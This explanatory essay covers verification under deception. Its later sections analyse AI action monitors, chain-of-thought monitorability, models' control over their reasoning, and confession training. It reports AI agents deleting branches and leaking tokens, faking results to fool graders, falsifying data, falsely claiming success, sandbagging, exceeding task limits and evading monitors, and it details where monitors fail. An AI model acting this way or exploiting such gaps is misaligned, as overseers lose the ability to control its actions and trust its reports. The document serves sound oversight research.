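If the bank treats a missing result better than a failed one, liars whose phones would fail have a reason to send nothing. Suppose 196 of the 9,800 honest phones (2%) can't get a result, and all 170 liars whose phones would fail withhold theirs. A report without a result then has about a 46% chance of being false. Some of the banking apps that MacDonald and Herwig found still referring only to SafetyNet may have made this mistake.

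Refusing every phone that sends no result would be just as bad during an outage, when honest phones can't get one either. A missing result then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the chance of a lie returns to 2% and the bank could allow payments of up to $245. Google advises developers to decide in advance how their servers should behave in a large outage. The bank should confirm the outage from its own records and Google's public status page, because a liar's phone could falsely report one. It may also want a limit lower than $245, since thieves could rush to exploit the outage.

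If a single result is missing, the bank can retry and then ask for another kind of proof. The Android Developers Blog recommends planning for retries, introducing enforcement gradually and being ready to help good users who run into trouble.

Ootani's score gives a missing check's weight to the remaining checks. In the simulations with missing or poor signals, this never led the system to refuse an honest trace. But at a pass mark of 0.7, the system caught only about a third of the false traces in four of the five conditions.

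### Secret checks and old estimates

Google advises developers to vary their system's responses, which makes the system harder to work out, but also to give users error messages that explain how to fix a problem, which helps adversaries too. A bank could be open about checks that don't depend on secrecy, such as attestation, and say less about the rest, though it should expect the secret checks to become less effective as adversaries learn how they work.

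The bank must therefore keep re-estimating how many liars each check catches. It can take a random sample of clean reports and test them against something outside the phone, such as a card payment in a shop. If 1.2% are false, a sample of 500 should contain about 6 lies. If liars have learned to avoid the flag and the share has risen to 2%, it should contain about 10, a difference that chance could explain. With a sample of 2,000, the expected counts are about 24 and 40, so the two rates are much easier to tell apart. If the outside test misses some lies, the bank will underestimate both rates.

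The bank can learn from appeals as well as from following up a sample of the customers it refuses. In *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), a case before Australia's Fair Work Commission, a delivery driver had answered 11 notices about problems such as packages that customers said they never received. Amazon gave evidence that the driver had successfully appealed 6 of them.

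### What mistakes cost honest people

Many home-care workers in the United States have to record electronically when and where each visit starts and ends. After official reports of fraud, Congress required this in 2016 for personal care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021) draws on interviews with 8 workers and 12 people receiving care in Ohio, Illinois and Texas.

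The interviewees described lost connections and systems that recorded the wrong start and finish times. As a result, some workers were paid late or paid the wrong amount, which was especially hard on people with low wages. Workers were responsible for getting the record corrected, which was often slow and complicated, and some relied on the disabled people they cared for to help. Twenty interviews can't show how common these errors were. Some interviewees also saw benefits, including that the system encouraged workers to arrive on time.

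Correct data can also cause problems. Marketplace's *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects* (2021) describes a care worker who stopped for a meal with her client after a doctor's appointment ran late. The next morning, her agency called to ask why she had clocked out at Pizza Hut. In a 2020 survey by the disability organisation the National Council on Independent Living, a third of respondents said they stayed home more often because they feared the tracking system would flag a visit as fraud and cost them wages. The council opposed the system, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

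Location flags can also be too common to mean much. Wachira and Kiriama (2026), in *Electronic Visit Verification as a Fraud Surveillance Instrument*, found them on 83.6% of 15,172 visits at one Massachusetts agency. Even if 10% of the visits were false and all of those were flagged, a flag would raise the chance that a visit was false only from 10% to 12%. Wachira and Kiriama also found that agencies could clear flagged visits by entering a reason, and they suspect that this hides fraud. It may, but an agency with that many flags would need a way to clear them even if all its workers were honest.

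Wachira and Kiriama treat impossible travel as much stronger evidence. They call the speeds implied by some workers' records, 87 to 230 miles per hour between visits, mathematical proof that someone fabricated the locations. But they also found that the agency entered visits in bulk on Fridays, and wrong times could produce impossible speeds even if the locations were correct.

### Appeals

The threshold for refusing someone depends on whose losses the verifier counts. Suppose a ride-hailing company would lose $2,000 by keeping a dishonest driver and $200 by replacing an honest one. It would dismiss any driver with more than a 9% chance of being dishonest. If the company also counted the $20,000 in income that an honest driver would lose, the threshold would be about 91%. A flag that leaves a 45% chance of fraud might justify delaying a payment, but it wouldn't justify dismissing the driver.

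Four Uber drivers challenged dismissals of this kind in an Amsterdam court. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber's systems had linked one driver to irregular trips and flagged another for suspected use of software to manipulate the driver app. Uber gave the drivers no further explanation and no right to appeal.

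Uber argued that its software only made the initial finding and that two employees made the final decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber hadn't shown how those employees influenced the outcome for three of the drivers. The court accepted that a person had been involved in the fourth case, because Uber had interviewed that driver before the dismissal. The ruling concerned Uber's procedure and disclosures, so it doesn't establish whether the accusations were true. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying.

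Human review helps little if the reviewer cannot consider the worker's explanation. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes an Australian case from April 2026 about customer ratings. The reviewers could consider only five prescribed matters, and the driver's explanation about parking and traffic was not among them. The Fair Work Commission ruled the dismissal unfair and held that a person must weigh the relevant considerations.

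Uber also argued that explaining its fraud checks would help people get around them, but the Dutch court did not accept this as a reason to disclose nothing. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, explains that the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and roughly how much each counted, but could withhold some details to protect trade secrets. This seems a sensible compromise, because a driver can't contest an accusation without knowing what it is based on. Uber could, for example, tell a driver which trips looked irregular without publishing the exact score that triggers an investigation.

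The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives people who find work through apps the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Only four member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026).

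## What should an AI monitor be shown of what the agent says?

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. Some companies now use a second program, called a monitor, to decide which of the agent's actions to allow. In this arrangement, the monitor is the verifier and the agent is the reporting party.

The model only writes text. To delete a file, a coding agent writes a "tool call" containing the command, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries it out. The harness can therefore send the proposed call and part of the session's record to the monitor first. If the monitor approves, the harness runs the command and passes the output to the agent. If not, the agent gets a refusal and can try something else.

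The monitor is often another language model, and it has to judge from text that several parties wrote.

| Input | Who writes it | What the monitor can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | The user | What the user wants and has allowed | They are often vague |
| Explanations | The agent | Why the agent thinks the action is right | The agent may be mistaken or making excuses |
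| Tool calls | The agent | What is about to run | The effect may depend on something outside the call |
| Tool outputs | Websites, files and other programs | Which objects exist and who owns them | An attacker may have planted instructions in them |
| Harness records and checks | The operator's software | What has happened and how things stand now | The agent may have changed what the harness measures |

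The agent writes both the explanations and the tool calls, but the tool calls are much better evidence of what it will do, because the harness runs them exactly as written. If an agent describes a command as tidying up and the command deletes a folder, the monitor can see the deletion. Some commands are less clear, such as one that deletes whatever folder a variable names when the variable is set somewhere the monitor can't see.

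A monitor can also be wrong about who wrote a message. An agent may give part of its job to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instructions where a user's messages would normally go. A monitor watching only the second agent could mistake those instructions for the user's wishes.

### How far the comparison with a phone goes

An agent can write a reassuring explanation for a harmful action about as easily as for a harmless one, so its explanations are weak evidence that an action is harmless. A bank has a similar problem when it receives coordinates from a customer's phone, because whoever controls the phone may be able to fake them.

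A customer who fakes a location is trying to deceive the bank, while an agent that causes damage may be trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, or make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Someone may have hijacked it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or file. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

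In two of the incidents at Anthropic, one agent deleted remote branches (separate lines of work on a shared server) after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Other companies' agents do similar things. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four agents received the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed an old settings file.

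A sincere explanation may be no more useful to the monitor than a dishonest one. An agent that wrongly believes a branch belongs to the user will say so as confidently as an agent that is right, so the statement's likelihood ratio is close to 1. But an honest agent that learns a rule will usually follow it, whereas a fraudster who learns a bank's rules uses them to avoid getting caught.

The comparison also fails because the reporting party owns the phone, while the agent usually runs on a machine its operator controls. The harness can therefore copy every tool call without relying on the agent to report it. The operator's advantage shrinks as the agent gets more access, because an agent that can run commands can also change files and settings that the harness relies on.

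### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, a language model it calls a classifier decides instead.

Claude Code can take many actions without review by the classifier. It can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can inspect those changes later. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the same material again and reasons before answering.

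The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something. It removes tool outputs because an attacker could have written them. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can block the action without seeing the file, because the user never asked for it.

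If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against prompt injection.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs, and the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and it describes adding the messages and outputs together, so it isn't clear which of them made the classifier worse.

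The results for the chosen design were:

| | Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real calls | Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about 9 of the 52 actions, so even if the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample was not random. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing.

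If only one call in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), a false positive rate of 0.4% would mean that about 98% of the classifier's blocks were mistakes. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry after a mistaken block. It learns why the classifier refused and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

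Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how carefully people would otherwise check the agent's actions. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Few people may be that careful. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that fatigue was part of the problem.

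### What the user agreed to

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent then tries a force-push, which can overwrite the history of the code on a shared server. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

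According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to clear a blocked action has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch the agent may overwrite. An approval normally covers one action, while a restriction such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose a restriction if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

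*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested auto mode on requests that deliberately leave the limits unclear and found that it missed 81% of actions that went too far. One reason is that the classifier never reviewed edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say the results don't contradict the 17% because their tasks were so different from Anthropic's.

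*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task to test the monitors in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The monitors approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each monitor judged only its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's rate is based on just 24 unauthorized actions.

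Of the 143 bad actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that neither the user nor any tool output had stated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. Even a careful person would have had to guess or ask. The high miss rates therefore partly reflect how little the monitors had been told.

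Yang and colleagues then submitted the same actions again, with a sentence added to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch. They also varied what the monitor received, using a common procedure with nine models:

| What the monitor received | Misses with the original request | Misses with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
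| The same, plus current facts about each target | 59% | 1% |

This is probably the best available evidence on what to show a monitor. Tool outputs didn't help when it was unclear what the agent was allowed to do, because knowing that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the monitor also knows that colleagues' files are off limits. Once the user had stated the limits, tool outputs helped a great deal. When agents cancelled jobs by number, the monitors missed 60% of the bad cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them, because the number alone doesn't show whose job it is.

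Anthropic's removal of tool outputs therefore has a drawback when users are clear about what they allow. But these tests didn't include attackers who planted instructions in the outputs, so they can't show whether the protection outweighs that drawback.

Stating the limits also changed the agents' behaviour. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an action outside the limits in a total of 384 runs. For an honest agent, a clearer instruction may prevent more damage than a better monitor.

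A monitor can also appear to improve without judging any better. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual classifier with a stronger model, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the stronger model refused to answer every time it reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. The stronger model also blocked far more of the legitimate actions.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on operations, such as refunds, that each appear twice with valid permission and twice without. A monitor that blocks everything therefore gets half the cases wrong. With one way of asking for a decision, a small model gave no usable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases. All of those operations stopped, so the model would have received credit for every forbidden one among them in a count of prevented harm.

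### Facts that the harness checks

The harness can give the monitor information about the agent's surroundings without passing on anything the agent has written about them. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find out what Anthropic's auto mode would miss. Anthropic responded in 2026, mainly by giving auto mode's classifier more context, including whether a repository (a project's store of code) is public or private and whether it contains unsaved work. It also added rules on handling data.

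In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the miss rate on these attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, which could have exaggerated the improvement. But on a set that Anthropic never saw, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. The rules and the extra facts were introduced together, so it is unclear how much the facts alone contributed.

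The facts are useful because the same command can be harmless in one situation and serious in another. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one could leak it. A command that resets a project's files does little harm if there is no unsaved work.

These facts depend less on the agent than its own account of them does, but the agent may still be able to change what the harness measures. For example, the harness checks for unsaved work by running `git status` itself, so the agent can't misreport the result, but the result depends on files and settings that the agent may be able to edit. According to Anthropic's documentation, the check lists new files even if the project's settings would normally hide them, which removes one way for the settings to distort the result.

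The classifier trusts only the code destinations set up before the session began, and treats any that the agent adds or changes later as external. Recording a fact before the agent starts work is a simple way to make it more independent of the agent, although an earlier session could already have altered it. The hosting service normally records whether a repository is public, so editing local files wouldn't change that, but an agent with the user's login might still be able to change the setting on the service.

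These weaknesses matter little if the agent is overeager or mistaken, because it has no reason to disguise the state of a repository. They matter much more if someone has hijacked the agent or it is deliberately deceptive. The check then has some of the same problems as an app that tries to detect rooting on a phone whose owner controls the operating system. The monitor has an advantage over the app, though, because the agent normally has to use tool calls to disguise the repository. If the monitor can see that the agent changed a setting, it can give less weight to any reading that depends on that setting.

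### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI shows its monitor more. Its coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex asks to do something outside these limits, a feature called Auto-review can send the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

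According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the updates Codex displays to the user, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. This material often lets the reviewer find out where "job abc123" came from, but the agent's framing and text from outside sources can also influence its decision.

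The reviewer can also make its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Such checks seem a good way to use an agent's explanations. If Codex says that a folder is only a temporary copy, the reviewer can look in the folder and base its decision on what it finds there.

More information doesn't help if the reviewer gives it too little weight. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests with clearly stated limits, Auto-review rated 76 of 84 bad actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In nearly all of those 16 cases, it mentioned in its reasons that the action was small, limited or reversible.

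Google chose a much more restrictive design for the AI agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a monitor that receives only a summary of data about each proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Parker acknowledges that the monitor has less context but argues that its job is simpler. A browser agent constantly reads pages written by strangers, so Google has more reason than most to keep those pages away from the monitor.

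### Why the companies' figures can't be compared

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The implied miss rate of 9.7% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI generated its dangerous actions, while Anthropic collected its 52 from real sessions. Anthropic's auto mode missed only 5.7% of the company's own synthetic data leaks, so which product looks safer depends on which of Anthropic's tests we use.

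The figures for harmless actions are also hard to compare. Auto-review refused 0.9% of the requests that reached it, compared with 0.4% for auto mode. But most of Codex's actions never reach Auto-review, so it stopped only about 0.07% of all actions. The companies also used different models and different definitions of a dangerous action.

One evaluation tested Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review on the same attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review. Most of the difference between the products therefore came from the agents rather than the monitors. The test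 covered only prompt injection. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that their own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands the user hadn't authorised, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also say it isn't a defence against a model deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

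## When is an AI system's account of itself evidence?

OpenAI's Auto-review reads Codex's messages to the user but not its reasoning, and Anthropic's classifier reads neither. A model can also give a third account by answering questions about its work afterwards. One small example from OpenAI contains all three accounts.

A user asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model noted that exact counts would be hard and wrote, "We should approximate but may not be exact." It then put a word count in brackets after each sentence, and some of the counts were wrong. When OpenAI asked it to report how well it had followed the instructions, it admitted it had missed the word counts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the false counts as a trick to fool the program that graded the letter.

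OpenAI's training affects these accounts in different ways. It grades answers on many things at once, including correctness, style and helpfulness, so an explanation that only looks right can earn a good grade. OpenAI says it avoids grading the chain of thought directly, so training mainly rewards reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer. OpenAI normally grades an answer to a later question like any other answer, although it has experimented with rewarding such answers for honesty alone.

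### What a monitor learns from reasoning

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how well a monitor can predict a specific fact about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. The monitor can do this even if the written reasoning is incomplete. For example, if a model skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, a monitor that knows some arithmetic can still follow it.

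Guan and colleagues at OpenAI used three kinds of test. In an intervention test, they change the prompt, for example by adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the model's answer. In a process test, the monitor checks the model's work for one of the few known solutions to a maths or physics problem. In an outcome test, the result shows what the model did. For example, if the model's program passes all the checks on an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated.

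They scored each monitor with

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 98% of honest work scores 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If 1% of sessions involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time but scores 0.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, was given an AI system's reasoning alone, its actions and final answer alone, or everything. It did much better with the reasoning alone than with the actions and answer alone, with an advantage in almost every setting, and generally did best with everything. Longer reasoning was usually more informative, so a company can make a system easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this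 takes more computing power and makes the system slightly less capable.

Seeing a model's reasoning helps because its actions often don't show what it knew. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission before certain actions but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A monitor that saw only the actions couldn't have distinguished these cases from honest misunderstandings.

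But Astra's behavior also showed that reasoning about a rule is poor evidence of obeying it. In a set of sessions that AISI thought likely to lead it to exceed the limits of its task, Astra considered those limits every time but still often exceeded them.

Some misbehaviour leaves little trace in a model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues gave models tasks they couldn't complete because a tool had failed or an image was missing, and some falsely reported success without any sign of the lie in their reasoning. This lie takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to write about it first. Monitors were also very bad at detecting when a user's opinion had swayed a model's moral judgement.

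OpenAI tried asking models about their work afterwards, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This made the models easier to monitor, especially if they had reasoned only briefly the first time. The reasoning a model wrote before answering was more useful to the monitor than the answer itself. Both came from the same model responding to the same question, so this is fairly direct evidence that a model's reasoning can be more informative than the answers it gives.

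### How far to trust the scores

A high score on an intervention test can hide many misses. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model without a hint guesses among four answers and picks the one that the hint would suggest 25% of the time. With the hint, it picks that answer 85% of the time, because it follows the hint in 80% of cases and guesses in the rest. The researchers can observe only the 25% and the 85%, so they know that the hint accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points. A monitor that flags that share of the hinted answers gets full marks for detection, even though it could have missed a quarter of the cases in which the model followed the hint (20 of 80).

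Chance caused a larger problem, because a hint that has no effect will still seem to have a small positive effect about half the time, and the original method kept those cases. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports that this had produced a false warning. In one test, a model's reasoning had seemed to become less informative late in training, but by then the model was hardly doing what the monitor was supposed to detect. The team now uses one part of the data to decide whether the hint had an effect and the other part to score the monitor.

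The outcome tests depend on correct labels. If a supposedly impossible coding task has a solution that its designers missed, the test will count a model that finds it as cheating and penalize a monitor that correctly clears the model. OpenAI found a similar problem when it tested Astra. In a test of whether the model got a user's consent, most of the monitor's apparent misses came from disagreements with the grader or gaps in what the monitor could see.

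The monitors in the original study were all OpenAI models, which may be unusually good at interpreting other OpenAI models. Many of the tests also involve no misbehaviour, so a monitor that can tell which theorem a model used might still be poor at spotting sabotage. Guan and colleagues did find some correlation between results on the harmless tests and results on the rest.

### Can a model control what it writes?

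Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misbehaves in 1% of sessions, and that a monitor finds suspicious reasoning in 80% of those sessions and in 2% of the honest ones. If the reasoning looks clean, the likelihood ratio for misbehaviour is 0.20 / 0.98, and the chance of misbehaviour falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If the agent learns to leave out half of the incriminating passages, the monitor catches only 40% of the bad sessions, and clean reasoning lowers the chance only to about 0.6%. If the agent can make its reasoning look equally innocent whatever it does, clean reasoning is no evidence of honesty, and the chance stays at 1%.

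A model's reasoning is good evidence only while the model doesn't shape it for the monitor, either because it isn't trying to or because it can't. A monitor can't easily check whether the model is trying, but researchers can at least test whether it is able to shape its reasoning, an ability they call controllability.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

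Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

Other researchers soon found reasons to doubt that low controllability would last. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), working with the AI evaluator METR, trained four models further on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. The models' average success rate on different instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but it suggests that training for some other purpose could raise controllability by accident. Scores had also risen across three OpenAI models, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2.

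The tests may also understate how much control models have over their reasoning. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that two open models nearly always began their reasoning with "Okay", even when the instructions required something else, so a model told to reason in capitals fails at the first word. A model could still begin with "Okay" and leave a plan out of its later reasoning, so failing this test is weak evidence that it can't hide one.

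Van Deventer and colleagues also compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models. On a physics test, models that were better at leaving out words or avoiding the first person tended to be harder to monitor (correlations of −0.55 and −0.37), while models that were better at adding text or changing its style tended to be easier to monitor. The pattern varied between tests, and 12 models are too few for firm conclusions. It seems reasonable to worry more about a model's ability to leave things out than about its ability to write in capitals, but a single controllability score combines both.

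### GPT-6 Astra

Scores later rose. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens, or word fragments), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from March, which weren't matched for length, but the increase across the three models is large. Astra could write long passages in alternating capital and lowercase letters, and could fill its reasoning with an unrelated scene while still answering the question correctly.

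OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. Unlike in earlier models, the increase came especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, so avoiding such pressure may not be enough to keep this control low.

Astra also has less need to write its reasoning down. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra had a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes on maths problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person.) A model that can do more without written reasoning can also misbehave in more ways without leaving evidence there, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

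On the standard monitorability tests, which don't encourage models to hide anything, a monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes none, and much of the gap closed when it wrote more. Astra's wording was occasionally a problem too. When it worked around an impossible coding requirement, it often described this as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way past the restriction.

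A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and part of this improvement was real. In one test, the model had to diagnose a patient from a prompt that sometimes included the patient's own opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence of that opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, while its reasoning tended to justify the diagnosis as if it had been reached independently. Astra's answers were therefore better evidence of the opinion's influence than the earlier model's, and its reasoning was worse evidence. A monitor's designer can't assume that private reasoning will always be the more candid account.

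When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, mainly on tasks that needed little written reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, so being able to mislead a monitor doesn't mean it usually tries to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the company needs ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought.

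### Rewarding a model for confessing

A model that has falsified its work can also give a false account of it when asked. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When answering some later questions, Astra repeated false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

In its work on confessions, OpenAI tried to remove a model's incentive to misreport its own behavior. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking gave its main answer, OpenAI asked it for a separate report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. Another model graded the report only for honesty, and the grade didn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that had cheated could therefore keep its reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

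In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why training a model to report its own cheating might work even if the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem properly and a 50% chance of cheating without the grader noticing. The model can then expect more reward from cheating. A false denial in its report might also fool the grader half the time. But an honest admission will probably convince the grader more often than that, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated. The model can then expect more reward for an honest report than for a false one.

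In one experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained a model on tasks like the letter with alternating sentence lengths, using a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and didn't admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it left unadmitted depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 10% if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, and 40% if it misbehaved in 11%. OpenAI says nearly all the failures to admit misbehaviour came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

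Barak and colleagues later examined a newer, somewhat improved version. Training made the model much more likely to name its misbehaviour as a failure, where before it had often said it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse only in a test where the model might deliberately answer badly because a high score would stop OpenAI from deploying it. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the high score. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the motive may be the most important part for a monitor.

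The argument for honest confessions is also weaker when a model reports that it did nothing wrong. A grader can check an admission by looking at the one fault the model names, but to check a clean report it has to search the whole answer for faults, which may be as hard as grading the answer. A trained confession is therefore probably better evidence when it admits a fault than when it denies one.

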